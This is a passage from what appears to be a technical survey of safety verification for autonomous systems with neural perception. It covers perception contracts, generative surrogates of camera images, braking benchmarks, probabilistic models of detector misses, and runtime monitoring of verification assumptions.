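The coverage figure is also less certain than the sample size suggests. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits fixed in advance, but the program fits each contract to the same samples it uses to measure coverage. It also uses the results to decide which conditions to discard. With 40,000 samples and a simple contract, the resulting error may be small, but measuring coverage on fresh samples would remove the doubt. The later simulations partly do this, and their coverage was higher, though they sampled the states differently.

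An average can also hide a condition in which the contract almost never holds. Coverage of 92.4% could mean that 7.6% of estimates fail at random, or that every estimate fails in 7.6% of the conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, a difference that a single average over both would hide.

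Conditions that nobody thought to vary can have a similar effect. For Sun and colleagues' quadcopter, the true position was initially outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements. This rate rose to 11.05% when they increased the delay between the camera and the other sensors, although the landing pad, the room and the perception software's basic method stayed the same.

Watson and colleagues object that contracts give no measure of how safe a system is when the network doesn't meet them. The proof doesn't apply to a network that breaks its contract, whether it does so once a year or every second. They instead assign probabilities to the network's errors.

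A contract can also allow occasional errors. Suppose the owner of the living room accepts temperatures from 18.5 to 21.5 °C. With exact readings, the thermostat keeps the room between 19.2 and 20.9 °C. A single completely wrong reading can leave the heater in the wrong setting for one minute, which takes the room to 18.9 or 21.3 °C at worst. Correct readings then bring the room back to its usual range within four minutes. The thermostat therefore meets the relaxed requirement whatever the wrong readings are, as long as at least four correct ones separate them.

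The weakest assumption of Păsăreanu and colleagues concerns sequences of estimates and allows some wrong ones when the aircraft has room to recover. Such a contract helps only if errors are isolated, and the coverage of single images cannot show whether they are. A low sun, for example, can degrade every image for the rest of an approach.

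## Modelling the images a camera could produce

A perception contract describes a network's estimates but not the images that produced them. The alternative is to model the images and run the actual network on them inside the proof. The verifier then computes the network's errors instead of relying on measured ones. This requires a mathematical description of the images the camera could take in each state, and the proof covers only the images in that description.

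### Letting every pixel vary

The simplest image set contains every image made by brightening or darkening each pixel of one picture by up to a fixed amount ε, independently of the others. Researchers mostly use such sets to study adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image make a network misread it. The sets also describe electrical sensor noise reasonably well.

Sets that let each pixel's brightness change by up to ε describe a moving camera badly. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a picture shows a white line on black tarmac. If the camera turns by the width of one pixel, the pixels along one edge of the line go from black to white. The set around the original picture contains the new one only if ε is 1, and it then contains every possible picture, including random static. With ε at 0.1, the set leaves out the turned view but still contains many speckled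 pictures that no working camera would take.

*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It scaled, rotated and shifted every test image. People would see almost no difference, but none of the altered images fell within the pixel sets that researchers normally use. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that simple rotations and shifts could make leading image classifiers fail.

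### Moving the objects in the picture

A more realistic set consists of the images produced by moving the objects in the picture. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, divide a scene into objects and specify how each one moves when the state changes. One of their test systems is a simulated robot with two linked arms. The first arm rotates about a fixed point, and the second rotates about the end of the first. The two arm angles determine all 30,000 numbers in a 100 by 100 pixel colour image of the robot.

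Given a range for each angle, the software bounds the brightness of every pixel between two linear functions of an object's position and rotation. It does this for each object separately, combines the objects into one picture, and passes the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. The result contains every state the simulated system can reach. At the largest image size, bounding the pictures for one time step took 4 to 26 seconds. The bounds were looser for larger images, but each image size had its own controller, so the cause is unclear.

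The method requires a scene that can be divided into objects with known movements, so it suits simple simulations better than a street. Another approach starts from photographs of a real place. Software fits a large number of soft, coloured blobs to the photographs, producing a Gaussian splat scene. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes a lower and an upper bound on every pixel for a continuous range of camera positions and angles, in scenes of up to 750,000 blobs.

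The hardest step is deciding which blob is in front. If several could be, merging the possible orders can give a bound as bright as pure white, which no single order would produce. Li and colleagues avoid this by working out whether one blob in each pair could hide the other. A later paper by Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), also titled *Abstract Rendering*, passes such bounds to the neural networks that process the images.

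### Drawing the picture with a network

A perception surrogate is a generative model that stands in for the camera and the scene during verification. It takes the state s and a few extra numbers z, called latent values, and draws an image g(s, z). The latent values account for differences between images taken in the same state. If C is the controller, including its perception network, and f describes the motion, one step of the system is

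s(k+1) = f( s(k), C( g(s(k), z(k)) ) ), with z(k) in Z.

The latent values are therefore a disturbance, and the box Z is the disturbance set. Since g and C are both neural networks, the verifier can join them into one network whose inputs are the state and the latent values instead of thousands of pixels.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this idea to the aircraft that taxis by camera. Their surrogate is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which one generates images and the other is trained to distinguish them from the training images. They trained it on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The joined network has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two latent values.

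To verify the whole loop, Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds the smallest and largest steering commands that the joined network can give, over all states in the cell and all latent values in Z. From this range, the software calculates where the aircraft could be one step later and lists every cell that overlaps that area. A cell is safe if no chain of listed cells leads from it off the runway. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on the runway, pointing roughly straight ahead.

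The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Training one version of the generator led to mode collapse, a common fault in which a GAN learns to produce only some of the images it should. That version apparently produced only images of the runway between the painted dashes of the centreline, so a proof using it would not have covered any image that showed a dash. Katz and colleagues chose a different generator after measuring how far each training image was from the closest image that each generator could produce.

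### Ten thousand braking problems

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) introduced a harder test. A car approaches a stationary vehicle from up to 60 metres away, at up to 30 m/s, and must stop before hitting it. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a second uses that estimate and the true speed to set the brakes. The surrogate is a GAN that generates a greyscale image from the distance and four latent values. A grid divides the states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. A cell counts as verified if the car stops in time from every state in it, whatever images the surrogate generates.

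Many cells contain states from which no controller could avoid a crash. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives the car's deceleration as 2.53 m/s² without braking and 7.93 m/s² with full braking. Stopping from 20 m/s therefore takes at least 25 metres. By a rough calculation from these figures, about 3,300 cells contain a state from which full braking is too late. Cai and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs from each cell and found failures in 3,463 cells, so most of the failures are due to the limits of the brakes rather than to the networks.

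When they checked one step at a time, they could not verify any cell, even those where the car is far away and almost stationary. This is because the tool records only which cell the car is in. Suppose the car is 59.4 metres from the obstacle and moving at 0.3 m/s. In one step it moves 1.5 centimetres, just into the next cell. At the following step, the tool has to cover every position in that cell, including 58.8 metres from the obstacle. Without braking, the speed drops to about 0.17 m/s, but this is still in the lowest speed cell, so the tool has to include 0.3 m/s again. In the model, the car can therefore advance a whole cell at every step without slowing down, and hit the obstacle after about 100 steps.

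Cai and colleagues reduced this error by joining several steps into one large network and returning to the grid only at the end. Over three steps, even the weakest deceleration stops the slow car. They verified 384 cells with two steps joined and 2,669 with three, leaving 3,868 unresolved. Longer chains were impractical because each step adds another copy of all the networks and four more latent values.

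Running the controller less often also left fewer cells unresolved. Reducing the rate from 20 images a second to ten left 7.4% of the cells unresolved, and reducing it to five left 3.5%. The car moves further in each step, so rounding to whole cells adds less error in total. But the number of cells with simulated failures rose by 1.7% at ten images a second and 4.4% at five. The slower controllers were slightly more dangerous but much easier to verify, so the number of verified cells is a poor way to choose between controllers.

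### Resolving the remaining cells

Akinwande and colleagues kept the same surrogate and the same networks but improved the analysis. They first used simulation to search each cell for failures. For the remaining cells, they calculated forward from the starting states and tightened the bounds by splitting the problem into smaller pieces. They then tried joining several steps, as Cai and colleagues had done. Finally, they calculated forward as far as was useful and worked backward from the collision, to show that the car could not get from one set to the other in the time left.

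| Surrogate and method | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. The two teams used different hardware, so the hours in the first row are not directly comparable with those in the other rows.

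Of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues left unresolved, 3,867 were safe in the surrogate and one contained a failure. The surrogate had not changed, so the earlier proofs failed because the analysis was too loose, not because the environment had too much freedom. The backward calculation verified the most cells, at 3,774, followed by the basic forward calculation with 2,208, the tighter version with 551 and joining steps with only three. Almost all of the computing time, about 1,030 hours, was spent on cells that the earlier method had not resolved.

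The software calculates its bounds with 32-bit numbers, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the result is sound against rounding errors. A falsified cell may also contain many safe states, since one failing run marks the whole cell as falsified.

### What the latent values stand for

The latent values of a GAN have no physical meaning, so limits for them are hard to choose. Katz and colleagues trained their generator with values between −1 and 1, but cut the range to ±0.8 for the proof because images generated from values near the limits often had visible faults. The smaller range removes unrealistic images, but nobody can say which runway conditions it also removes.

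The braking benchmark has a more serious version of this problem. Cai and colleagues list the generator's four latent values as draws from a standard normal distribution, but for verification they limited each value to ±0.01. A normal draw falls in that range about 0.8% of the time, and all four do so about four times in a billion. The proof therefore covers a tiny part of the variation that the generator was trained to produce. The fully resolved benchmark gives good evidence about the analysis but little about whether the car would brake safely in varied conditions.

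Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the latent values in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. A world model is a network that learns to generate the observations of an environment, and theirs generates exactly one image for each state. They train it to be most accurate in the parts of the image that most affect the controller's command, which they find by covering small patches and measuring how much the command changes. They also penalise any difference between the controller's commands for the generated image and the real one.

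Geng and colleagues compared this model with a GAN on a braking car and three standard control tasks, all simulated. Its images were closer to the originals, and the calculated range for the safety margin was between 1.9 and 69 times narrower. Part of this gain comes from giving the environment less freedom. If the image depends only on the state, as they assume, latent values can only add variation that the camera would not produce, so removing them loses nothing. On a real road, the same distance can produce many different images, and a model with one image per state includes only one of them.

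Even without latent values, the images caused most of the remaining overestimation in the calculated sets. Geng and colleagues compared these sets with simulated runs and attributed 67% to 78% of the excess to the surrogate and controller networks, and the rest to the equations of motion. In a version of the braking task with four uncertain quantities, their best method left 56% of the starting states undecided after 800 seconds on an ordinary processor.

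Akinwande and colleagues reintroduced latent values but gave them a physical meaning. In their colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent value is the sun's height, from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon. The distance and speed determine the shapes in the image, and the sun's height then brightens or darkens each colour channel. They trained the model on 150 simulated drives, each labelled with the sun's height. A safety proof for this model therefore refers to a stated range of lighting, although the model learned the effects of that lighting from examples.

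The world model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the colour GAN of Cai and colleagues. On images not used in training, it scored 0.82 for structural similarity (identical images score 1), while the GAN scored 0.49. But the test conditions favoured the world model. The test images came from 50 more drives recorded in the same way as its training drives, and it was given the true height of the sun for each image. The GAN was trained on different data, which Cai and colleagues did not publish, and its latent values were kept at the middle of their range.

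### Colour images and attention

With this surrogate, the procedure resolved more than 80% of the colour benchmark. Of the 1,825 unresolved cells, 1,822 had not yet been analysed, so they are not evidence that the method fails. But they may need more computation than the resolved cells. On the grey benchmark, the first 80% of the cells took 160 GPU-hours and the rest took 880. If the colour benchmark follows the same pattern, Akinwande and colleagues expect it to take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

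They also made the problem easier by changing the perception network. The original colour benchmark uses attention, which weighs each part of an image against every other part. Researchers cannot yet efficiently compute tight bounds for attention, so the results in the table are for a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels. To measure the difference, Akinwande and colleagues gave three networks about ten GPU-hours each, starting from the same block of 100 cells.

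| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention network of the original size | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.17 m |

The most accurate network needed about 12 times as much computation per verified cell as the convolutional one. An engineer who needs a proof may therefore have to accept a network that estimates distances less accurately. Cai and colleagues did verify 5,707 cells with an attention network and a colour GAN, but only at ten images a second, and the calculation took about 3,600 hours.

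### Light that changes at every step

The sun stays at one height during each training drive, but the proof allows the environment to change the sun's height with every image, so the light can switch between sunrise and noon 20 times a second. The GAN's latent values can also change freely at each step.

This freedom is an over-approximation, so a successful proof still holds, but a falsified cell could be a false alarm if every failing run in it depends on the flicker. In the colour benchmark, this could be true of at most about 200 of the 3,498 falsified cells, because the other 3,300 or so contain a state from which even full braking is too late, whatever image the camera produces. The flicker may also make some safe cells harder to verify.

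The model could instead treat the sun's height as a fixed but unknown quantity, like the length of a truck in a traffic model, but the verifier would then have to track it from step to step. It is simpler to split the range into nine bands of 10 degrees and verify each one separately. The sun's height could then change between steps only within a band, but the verifier would have up to nine times as many cases to check.

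### From the surrogate to the real camera

A learned surrogate is not necessarily an over-approximation, because it may be unable to generate some images that the camera could take. Cai and colleagues, Geng and colleagues, and Akinwande and colleagues all say that their guarantees hold only for the surrogate. They also trained their surrogates on simulated images, so there is a second gap, between the simulator and the world. A surrogate trained on images with the sun at different heights will not generate rain or fog unless its training images included them.

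One way to narrow the gap is to surround each drawn image with a pixel set large enough to cover the surrogate's errors. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of variation as future work. For the colour world model, however, the typical error is about 12% of the full brightness range, and some pixels must have larger errors. A pixel set that large would again contain a huge number of unreal images, and the proof would probably fail.

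The size of the pixel set could vary across the image. *QuantileGS* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to bound each pixel's difference between an image rendered from a Gaussian splat scene and a real photograph. With a coverage target of 90%, the bounds held for 89.6% of pixels on one collection of scenes and 92.1% on another. This guarantee is an average over pixels and does not apply to whole images. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, 90% coverage would leave about 100 pixels outside their bounds, so a proof that relied on the bounds would not apply to that image.

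*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* instead makes the safety guarantee depend on a separate statistical claim that the model is valid in the new environment. For some surrogates, engineers could test such a claim without comparing pixels. The method of Katz and colleagues uses only the range of steering commands in each cell. If a real image produces a command in that range, the proof covers that step even if the generator could not produce the image. The range therefore works like a perception contract for commands, and engineers can measure how often real images satisfy it. The later methods are tighter partly because they track how the command depends on the state and the latent values, so the command from a real image would have to fit that relationship too.

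## Giving probabilities to part of the environment

A limit on the size of an error suits a network that estimates a distance or a heading. It does not apply to the many perception networks that produce a yes-or-no output, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead, because an error in that output has no size.

Suppose a car brakes automatically only when a detector reports an obstacle. If the model allows the detector to give any output, the detector can miss the obstacle in every frame. The car then never brakes and hits the obstacle, so the proof fails, as it did for the taxiing aircraft when its estimates could be anything. A modeller could rule out more than two misses in a row, but nobody can guarantee that limit for a neural network. Engineers can measure how often the network misses, so the modeller can use that figure to give misses a probability and leave other parts of the environment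 nondeterministic.

### Chance and free choice in one model

A Markov decision process (MDP), such as the model of the orchard game, combines chance with free choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for each of those actions. Here the controller is fixed, so the environment picks the actions, and does so to cause a failure.

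An ordinary MDP requires exact probabilities, which measurements never give. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys models that replace each distribution with a set of allowed ones. In an interval MDP, each transition has a lower and an upper limit on its probability. A convex MDP allows any convex set of distributions, meaning that any blend of two allowed distributions is also allowed. Interval MDPs are a special case. If a detector may miss an obstacle in up to 4% of frames and misplace it in up to 4%, intervals permit errors in 8% of frames. A convex set can also require the combined error rate to stay below 5%.

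Let V(s) be the highest probability of failure that the environment can bring about from state s. V is 1 in a failed state and 0 where failure is impossible. Elsewhere,

V(s) = max over a, max over P in U(s, a), of Σ P(s′)·V(s′),

where U(s, a) is the set of allowed distributions for action a and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A tool starts with V at 0 everywhere except in the failed states and applies the rule until the values settle. With intervals, the second maximum is easy to find. The tool gives every next state its minimum probability, then hands out the remainder, starting with the most dangerous state and filling each up to its maximum.

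The environment therefore sets the odds within the stated limits, but it cannot decide how the draw comes out.

### Three misses in a row

Suppose the car can stop in time if the detector registers the obstacle in at least one of three frames. The model needs five states: no misses yet, one miss, two misses, braking, and crashed. In each frame, the detector misses with a probability between 1% and 5%, whatever happened in earlier frames. Working backwards, the maximum crash probability V is 0.05 after two misses, 0.05² = 0.0025 after one, and 0.05³ = 0.000125 at the start. On average, at most 125 in a million approaches end in a crash, whereas the purely nondeterministic model allows a crash on every approach.

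The requirement also has to change. "The car never crashes" is still false in this model, so the proof establishes an upper limit on the probability of a crash over a stated period. At a crash probability of 0.000125 per approach, a car that makes about 5,500 independent approaches has an even chance of crashing at least once.

The calculation is also valid only if the 5% limit holds whatever happened in earlier frames. Test results usually show only that the detector misses 5% of frames on average. Suppose 5% of approaches take place in fog, where the detector misses every frame, and it misses nothing in clear air. The average is still 5%, but the probability of three misses in a row is also 5%, which is 400 times the calculated value. It can't exceed 5%, because three misses in a row include a miss in the first frame.

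Weaker dependence between misses does almost as much harm. If the average miss rate is 5% but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 4%. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle with a detector of this kind, which switched at random between detecting the vehicle and missing it. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further improvement. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, and if the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate.

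In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) worked through a more realistic case. A car with a laser-based detector that runs ten times a second approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Tracking software keeps tracking the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and they calculated that a crash would take at least five more misses. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 test frames, a rate they raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more in the 55 frames of an approach is about 0.0000115. Without independence, 14 or more misses could occur in up to 26% of approaches at the same average rate of 6.7%.

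Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a detector's misses are independent from frame to frame for typical cars, but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. They also treat position errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but treat those caused by a car's reflective surface as recurring in every frame.

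The results for crowded scenes show that a shortage of data can affect the calculated probability more than the measured miss rate does. The measured rate was 4.5%, slightly lower than in ordinary scenes, but it came from only 67 frames, so the allowance for sampling error raised it to 11%. The resulting probability of 14 misses was about 180 times higher than in ordinary scenes.

### Conditions that stay fixed

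A model can represent fog by recording the weather in the state, with a separate miss rate for each kind of weather. An unobserved condition that stays the same throughout a run is harder to handle. Suilen and colleagues describe multi-environment MDPs for this purpose. The modeller lists several complete MDPs, and the environment picks one at the start and must keep it.

Standard methods for interval and convex MDPs instead let the environment choose separately in every state, which can add behaviour that the real system cannot show. Suppose a camera has a fixed focus, either near or far, and misses 1% of objects at the distance it is focused on and 10% at the other. A crash requires one miss at each distance. With either focus, the probability of a crash is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1%, but if the environment can change the focus between frames, the probability can reach 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

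Ruling out such combinations makes the calculation much harder. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that state-by-state rules like the one for V work in general only if the choices in different states are independent. According to Suilen and colleagues, evaluating a fixed policy against a convex set takes polynomial time if the choices are independent and is NP-hard otherwise.

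### Building the intervals from test data

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, construct an interval MDP for a real detector. Their car approaches a stationary obstacle and must stay more than 5 metres away. It brakes lightly or fully depending on its distance and speed, but only while the detector reports the obstacle.

1. Divide the range of distances into bins.
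2. In each bin, count how often the detector saw the obstacle in test data, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval. This is a standard range for an unknown probability, and its true confidence is never lower than the stated one.
3. Widen each interval at both ends, because the detection probability changes within a bin. The amount comes from a smooth curve fitted to all the data by logistic regression, and equals the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in the bin.

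All the intervals have to be right at once, so the method divides the permitted chance of error among them. For 95% confidence overall with 20 bins, each interval needs 99.75% confidence.

One of their detectors is synthetic, with a known probability of seeing an obstacle x metres away:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1·(x − 35))).

This probability is 95% at 5 metres, 50% at 35 and 18% at 50. Between 30 and 40 metres it falls from 62% to 38%. With 1,000 test frames in that bin, a 99.75% interval extends about 5 percentage points either side of the average, which is near 50%, so it excludes the true values at both ends of the bin. The third step widens the interval by another 24 points on each side. Bins one metre wide would need only 2.5 points of widening, but with about 100 frames in each and ten times as many bins, the intervals would extend about 18 points either side unless more data were collected.

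Cleaveland and colleagues combine the detector model with a nondeterministic model of the car and its controller, then use the model checker PRISM to compute the lowest and highest probability of staying safe. They prove that the real system's probability lies between the two with at least the chosen confidence, provided that the car model contains every real behaviour and the widening is at least as large as the true variation within each bin. The proof also assumes that each frame's detection probability depends only on the car's current state, so it does not cover fog or an unusual obstacle that causes one miss after another.

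They compared the method with three simpler ones, using the synthetic detector and then the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. The table shows when each method's range contained the system's probability of staying safe, as measured in simulation.

| Detection probabilities | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Widened intervals (full method) | At every bin width | At every bin width |
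| Intervals without widening | Only with very small bins | Only with small bins |
| Measured rates, no intervals | Much as in the row above, with narrower ranges | Never |
| Confidence intervals of the fitted curve | Almost the same ranges as with the true probabilities | Not with small bins |

The fitted curve did well on the synthetic detector because that detector follows exactly that kind of curve. In CARLA, none of the three simpler methods was conservative at every bin width. Using measured rates directly, as earlier studies had done, was the worst.

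The braking system performed badly. The car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s and crashed in 330 of 500 simulated runs. The experiment therefore supports the method's risk estimates, but does not show that the method can certify a safe car. It also tests the independence assumption only lightly. The 181,000 frames behind the CARLA intervals came from 500 drives, so many were nearly identical, and the obstacle was always the same red Toyota Prius.

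### Programs that generate environments

A table of transition probabilities is practical for one obstacle and one distance, but a road scene has too many states. A probabilistic program instead describes a distribution by generating samples from it, and Scenic is a language for writing such programs. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) used Scenic to recreate a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a human driver turned left into an automated car after stopped traffic had hidden the two cars from each other. The program puts one car on the through lane and another on the turning lane. It shifts a stopped car sideways by a random amount, up to half a metre, and places another 5 to 8 metres behind it. Each run produces a new starting scene, which a simulator plays out. Dreossi and colleagues used these runs to work out how much warning an intersection with its own sensors would have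 to give to prevent the crash.

The same program can support a worst-case search if the software ignores the probabilities and searches the ranges for failures. In another test, a car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search uncovered a case where the vehicle behind the cones was orange and the neural network failed to detect the cones, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. A search is better than random sampling at finding such failures, but random sampling estimates how often they happen.

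### Proving one part and testing the rest

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses Scenic programs to combine testing with proof. The tool divides a system into components and gives each a contract stating what the component guarantees and under which assumptions. A contract can be supported by simulation, a proof checked by the program Lean 4, or an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool then calculates a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement in scenes drawn from the Scenic program.

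Their first case study is an emergency brake with three distance sensors. The radar is accurate to 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser is equally accurate in suitable weather. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. When both guarantees apply, two readings lie within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so the median does too, whatever the camera's reading. This argument covers 35% of the scenes without simulation, so all the testing time can go to the other 65%.

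Eight hours of testing with the tool gave a probability of at least 95.59% that the distance estimate is accurate, with 99.9% confidence. Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes work as specified with a probability of at least 99%, also with 99.9% confidence. The chance that either part fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failure, so the lower bound for the whole system is 94.59%, with 99.8% confidence. Testing the distance estimate over all scenes for eight hours gave 91.55%. Vin and colleagues report that their method exceeded that figure within 15 minutes.

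The published test counts are a reason for caution about this comparison. In the ordinary test, the distance estimate was wrong in 220 of 3,594 valid runs (6.1%). In the combined analysis, it was wrong in 197 of the 3,643 valid runs outside the guaranteed conditions (5.4%). If it were never wrong inside those conditions, the error rate over all scenes should be about 3.5%, and the difference from 6.1% is too large to be chance. Either the simulated sensors did not always meet the guarantees that the proof assumed, or the two tests differed in some other way. Most of the three-point gain comes from this discrepancy, and only about half a point comes from the larger number of runs.

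The second case study, a simulated drone that flies along a wall in wind, gives a clearer comparison. Neither analysis recorded a failure. With n successful runs and no failures, the lower limit on the probability of success at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). Ordinary testing completed 1,752 runs in eight hours, which gives 99.61%. The combined method simulated 1,738 runs and counted another 1,980 as safe by proof, which gives 99.81%. Vin and colleagues took a long time to write the Lean proofs for the brake by hand, while the AI tool Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes, and Lean checks both in the same way.

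These figures describe the simulated systems. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between the simulator and the real world to future work.

### When the odds change

Probabilities remove the implausible worst cases that make a nondeterministic proof fail. The possibility that a detector misses a thousand frames in a row adds almost nothing to the calculated risk, provided the assumed distribution is right.

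If one broken-down vehicle in a hundred is orange, a network that always fails in front of orange ones scores only about one percentage point lower in a random test. It would fail far more often in a town where the taxis are orange, and somebody who wanted to cause a crash could make it fail every time by parking an orange car behind the cones. Both are cases of distribution shift, which undermines any limit estimated from data. Wider confidence intervals do not account for it.

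A worst-case proof holds against any adversary who stays within its assumed limits. The guarantee from a probabilistic proof can fail even when the model allows every event that occurs, because an adversary can make rare events happen more often than the model assumes.

The modeller can therefore decide separately for each part of the environment whether to assume probabilities for it. Suppose the detector misses with a probability of at most 1% per frame in clear air and at most 60% in fog, whatever happened in earlier frames. Three misses in a row then have a probability of at most 0.000001 in clear air and 0.216 in fog. If the model assumes that at most 2% of approaches take place in fog, the overall limit is about 0.0043. If the model leaves the weather nondeterministic, the limit is 0.216, which is 50 times higher but holds however often the car drives in fog.

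## Checking the assumptions in operation and judging the guarantee

The thermostat's proof shows that the room stays between 19 and 21 °C if it loses between 0 and 0.5 degrees a minute. Engineers can check the proof before the thermostat leaves the factory, but they cannot check the heat-loss assumption until the thermostat is in a room. Similarly, *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* states that verifying a software component before deployment does not in general rule out errors in use, because whether its assumptions hold remains unknown until its environment is determined. Engineers can partly address this problem with runtime monitoring, in which software checks the assumptions while the system operates.

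The thermostat already has the data it needs. From two successive readings and the heater setting, it can calculate the heat loss over the past minute:

w(k) = T(k) + 0.5·u(k) − T(k+1).

A result outside the range from 0 to 0.5 means that the assumption has failed, but the check can detect this too late. If somebody opens a window and the room cools from 19.5 to 18.9 °C within a minute, the next reading shows that both the assumption and the requirement have already been violated.

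An earlier warning requires a stricter threshold and a reason to believe the loss can't jump past it. If the loss changes by at most 0.02 degrees a minute from one minute to the next, an alarm at 0.4 leaves at least four minutes before the loss can exceed 0.5. This works when the weather slowly turns colder, but not for the window, which also breaks the limit on the rate of change.

### Looking for assumptions the system can check

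*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) seeks assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that the system can monitor. The system must be able to evaluate each assumption efficiently from its own state, sensor readings and commands. Any assumption that fails must do so early enough for the system to react before the requirement fails too.

The requirement may have to change, because a car can't monitor its distance from objects it doesn't detect. Seshia replaces "never hit anything" with "hit nothing that the sensors detect within the next few seconds". The new requirement is sound only if the sensors detect everything the car could hit in that time.

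Seshia describes an earlier algorithm for systems with finitely many states. In the example, car A must keep car B in view on a road divided into squares, while car C may cut in between them.

1. Consider only assumptions of the form "if the cars are in these squares now, they will not be in those squares at the next step". A monitor can check these by comparing two successive readings.
2. Build a graph of all the ways in which the other cars can force a violation.
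3. Cut the graph at least T steps before any violation. Each link in the cut becomes a move that the environment must not make. Every link has a cost, which represents the penalty for raising an alarm and handing over control, and the software picks the cheapest cut.

With T = 1, the result is a list of three forbidden moves. If the other cars make one of them, car A alerts its driver one step before it could lose sight of car B. A human driver may need more than one step, which would require a larger T and an earlier cut. Seshia notes that the method is hard to scale to large systems and uses a very simple model of the sensors.

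### One model for the proof and the monitor

A monitor should check the assumptions that the proof used, but an environment model and a monitor written separately can easily differ in what they assume. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) avoid this in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* by generating both from a single description of the environment.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the idea on a cruise-control program that reacts to four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. In the least restricted model, any combination can occur at any moment. Proving one property, roughly that the car always gets back to a state where it believes it is safe or is braking, took 20 minutes and involved 949 states. When they assumed that the driver accelerates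 only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, the same proof took under five minutes and involved 355 states.

These assumptions only saved time for the first version of the program, but the property depends on them in the second. The second version never overrides the driver, so a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation can prevent the car from braking. The property is therefore false in the least restricted model and holds when the assumptions restrict the driver. Ferrando and colleagues caused a crash in a motorway simulator by accelerating when it was unsafe, and the monitor logged the broken assumption at that moment.

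The log shows why the crash happened but doesn't prevent it. It would be more useful during testing, when developers can still revise the assumption and repeat the proof. Ferrando and colleagues say that a system in use should respond to a violation by handing control to a human or a fail-safe system, or by triggering new reasoning about whether it is still safe.

### Observing, warning and falling back

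Some assumptions are hard to check in time. The RSS formula for following distance assumes a limit on how hard the car in front can brake, but the car behind can't measure the true limit until the front car brakes hard. A perception contract limits the difference between an estimate and the true state, but the system can't measure the true state directly. A second sensor can help, although the monitor then depends on that sensor's accuracy.

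Seshia works through the timing for an automated car that drives at 20 m/s past a slow queue in the next lane, where any car might pull out. The lanes are 3 metres wide and the cars 2 metres, so neighbouring cars in the middle of their lanes have a 1-metre gap between them. The automated car needs 40 metres to stop. Seshia concludes that it is safe if the nearest car in the queue moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next at less than 0.5 m/s. The other three cars in the queue are beyond the braking distance, so they may do anything.

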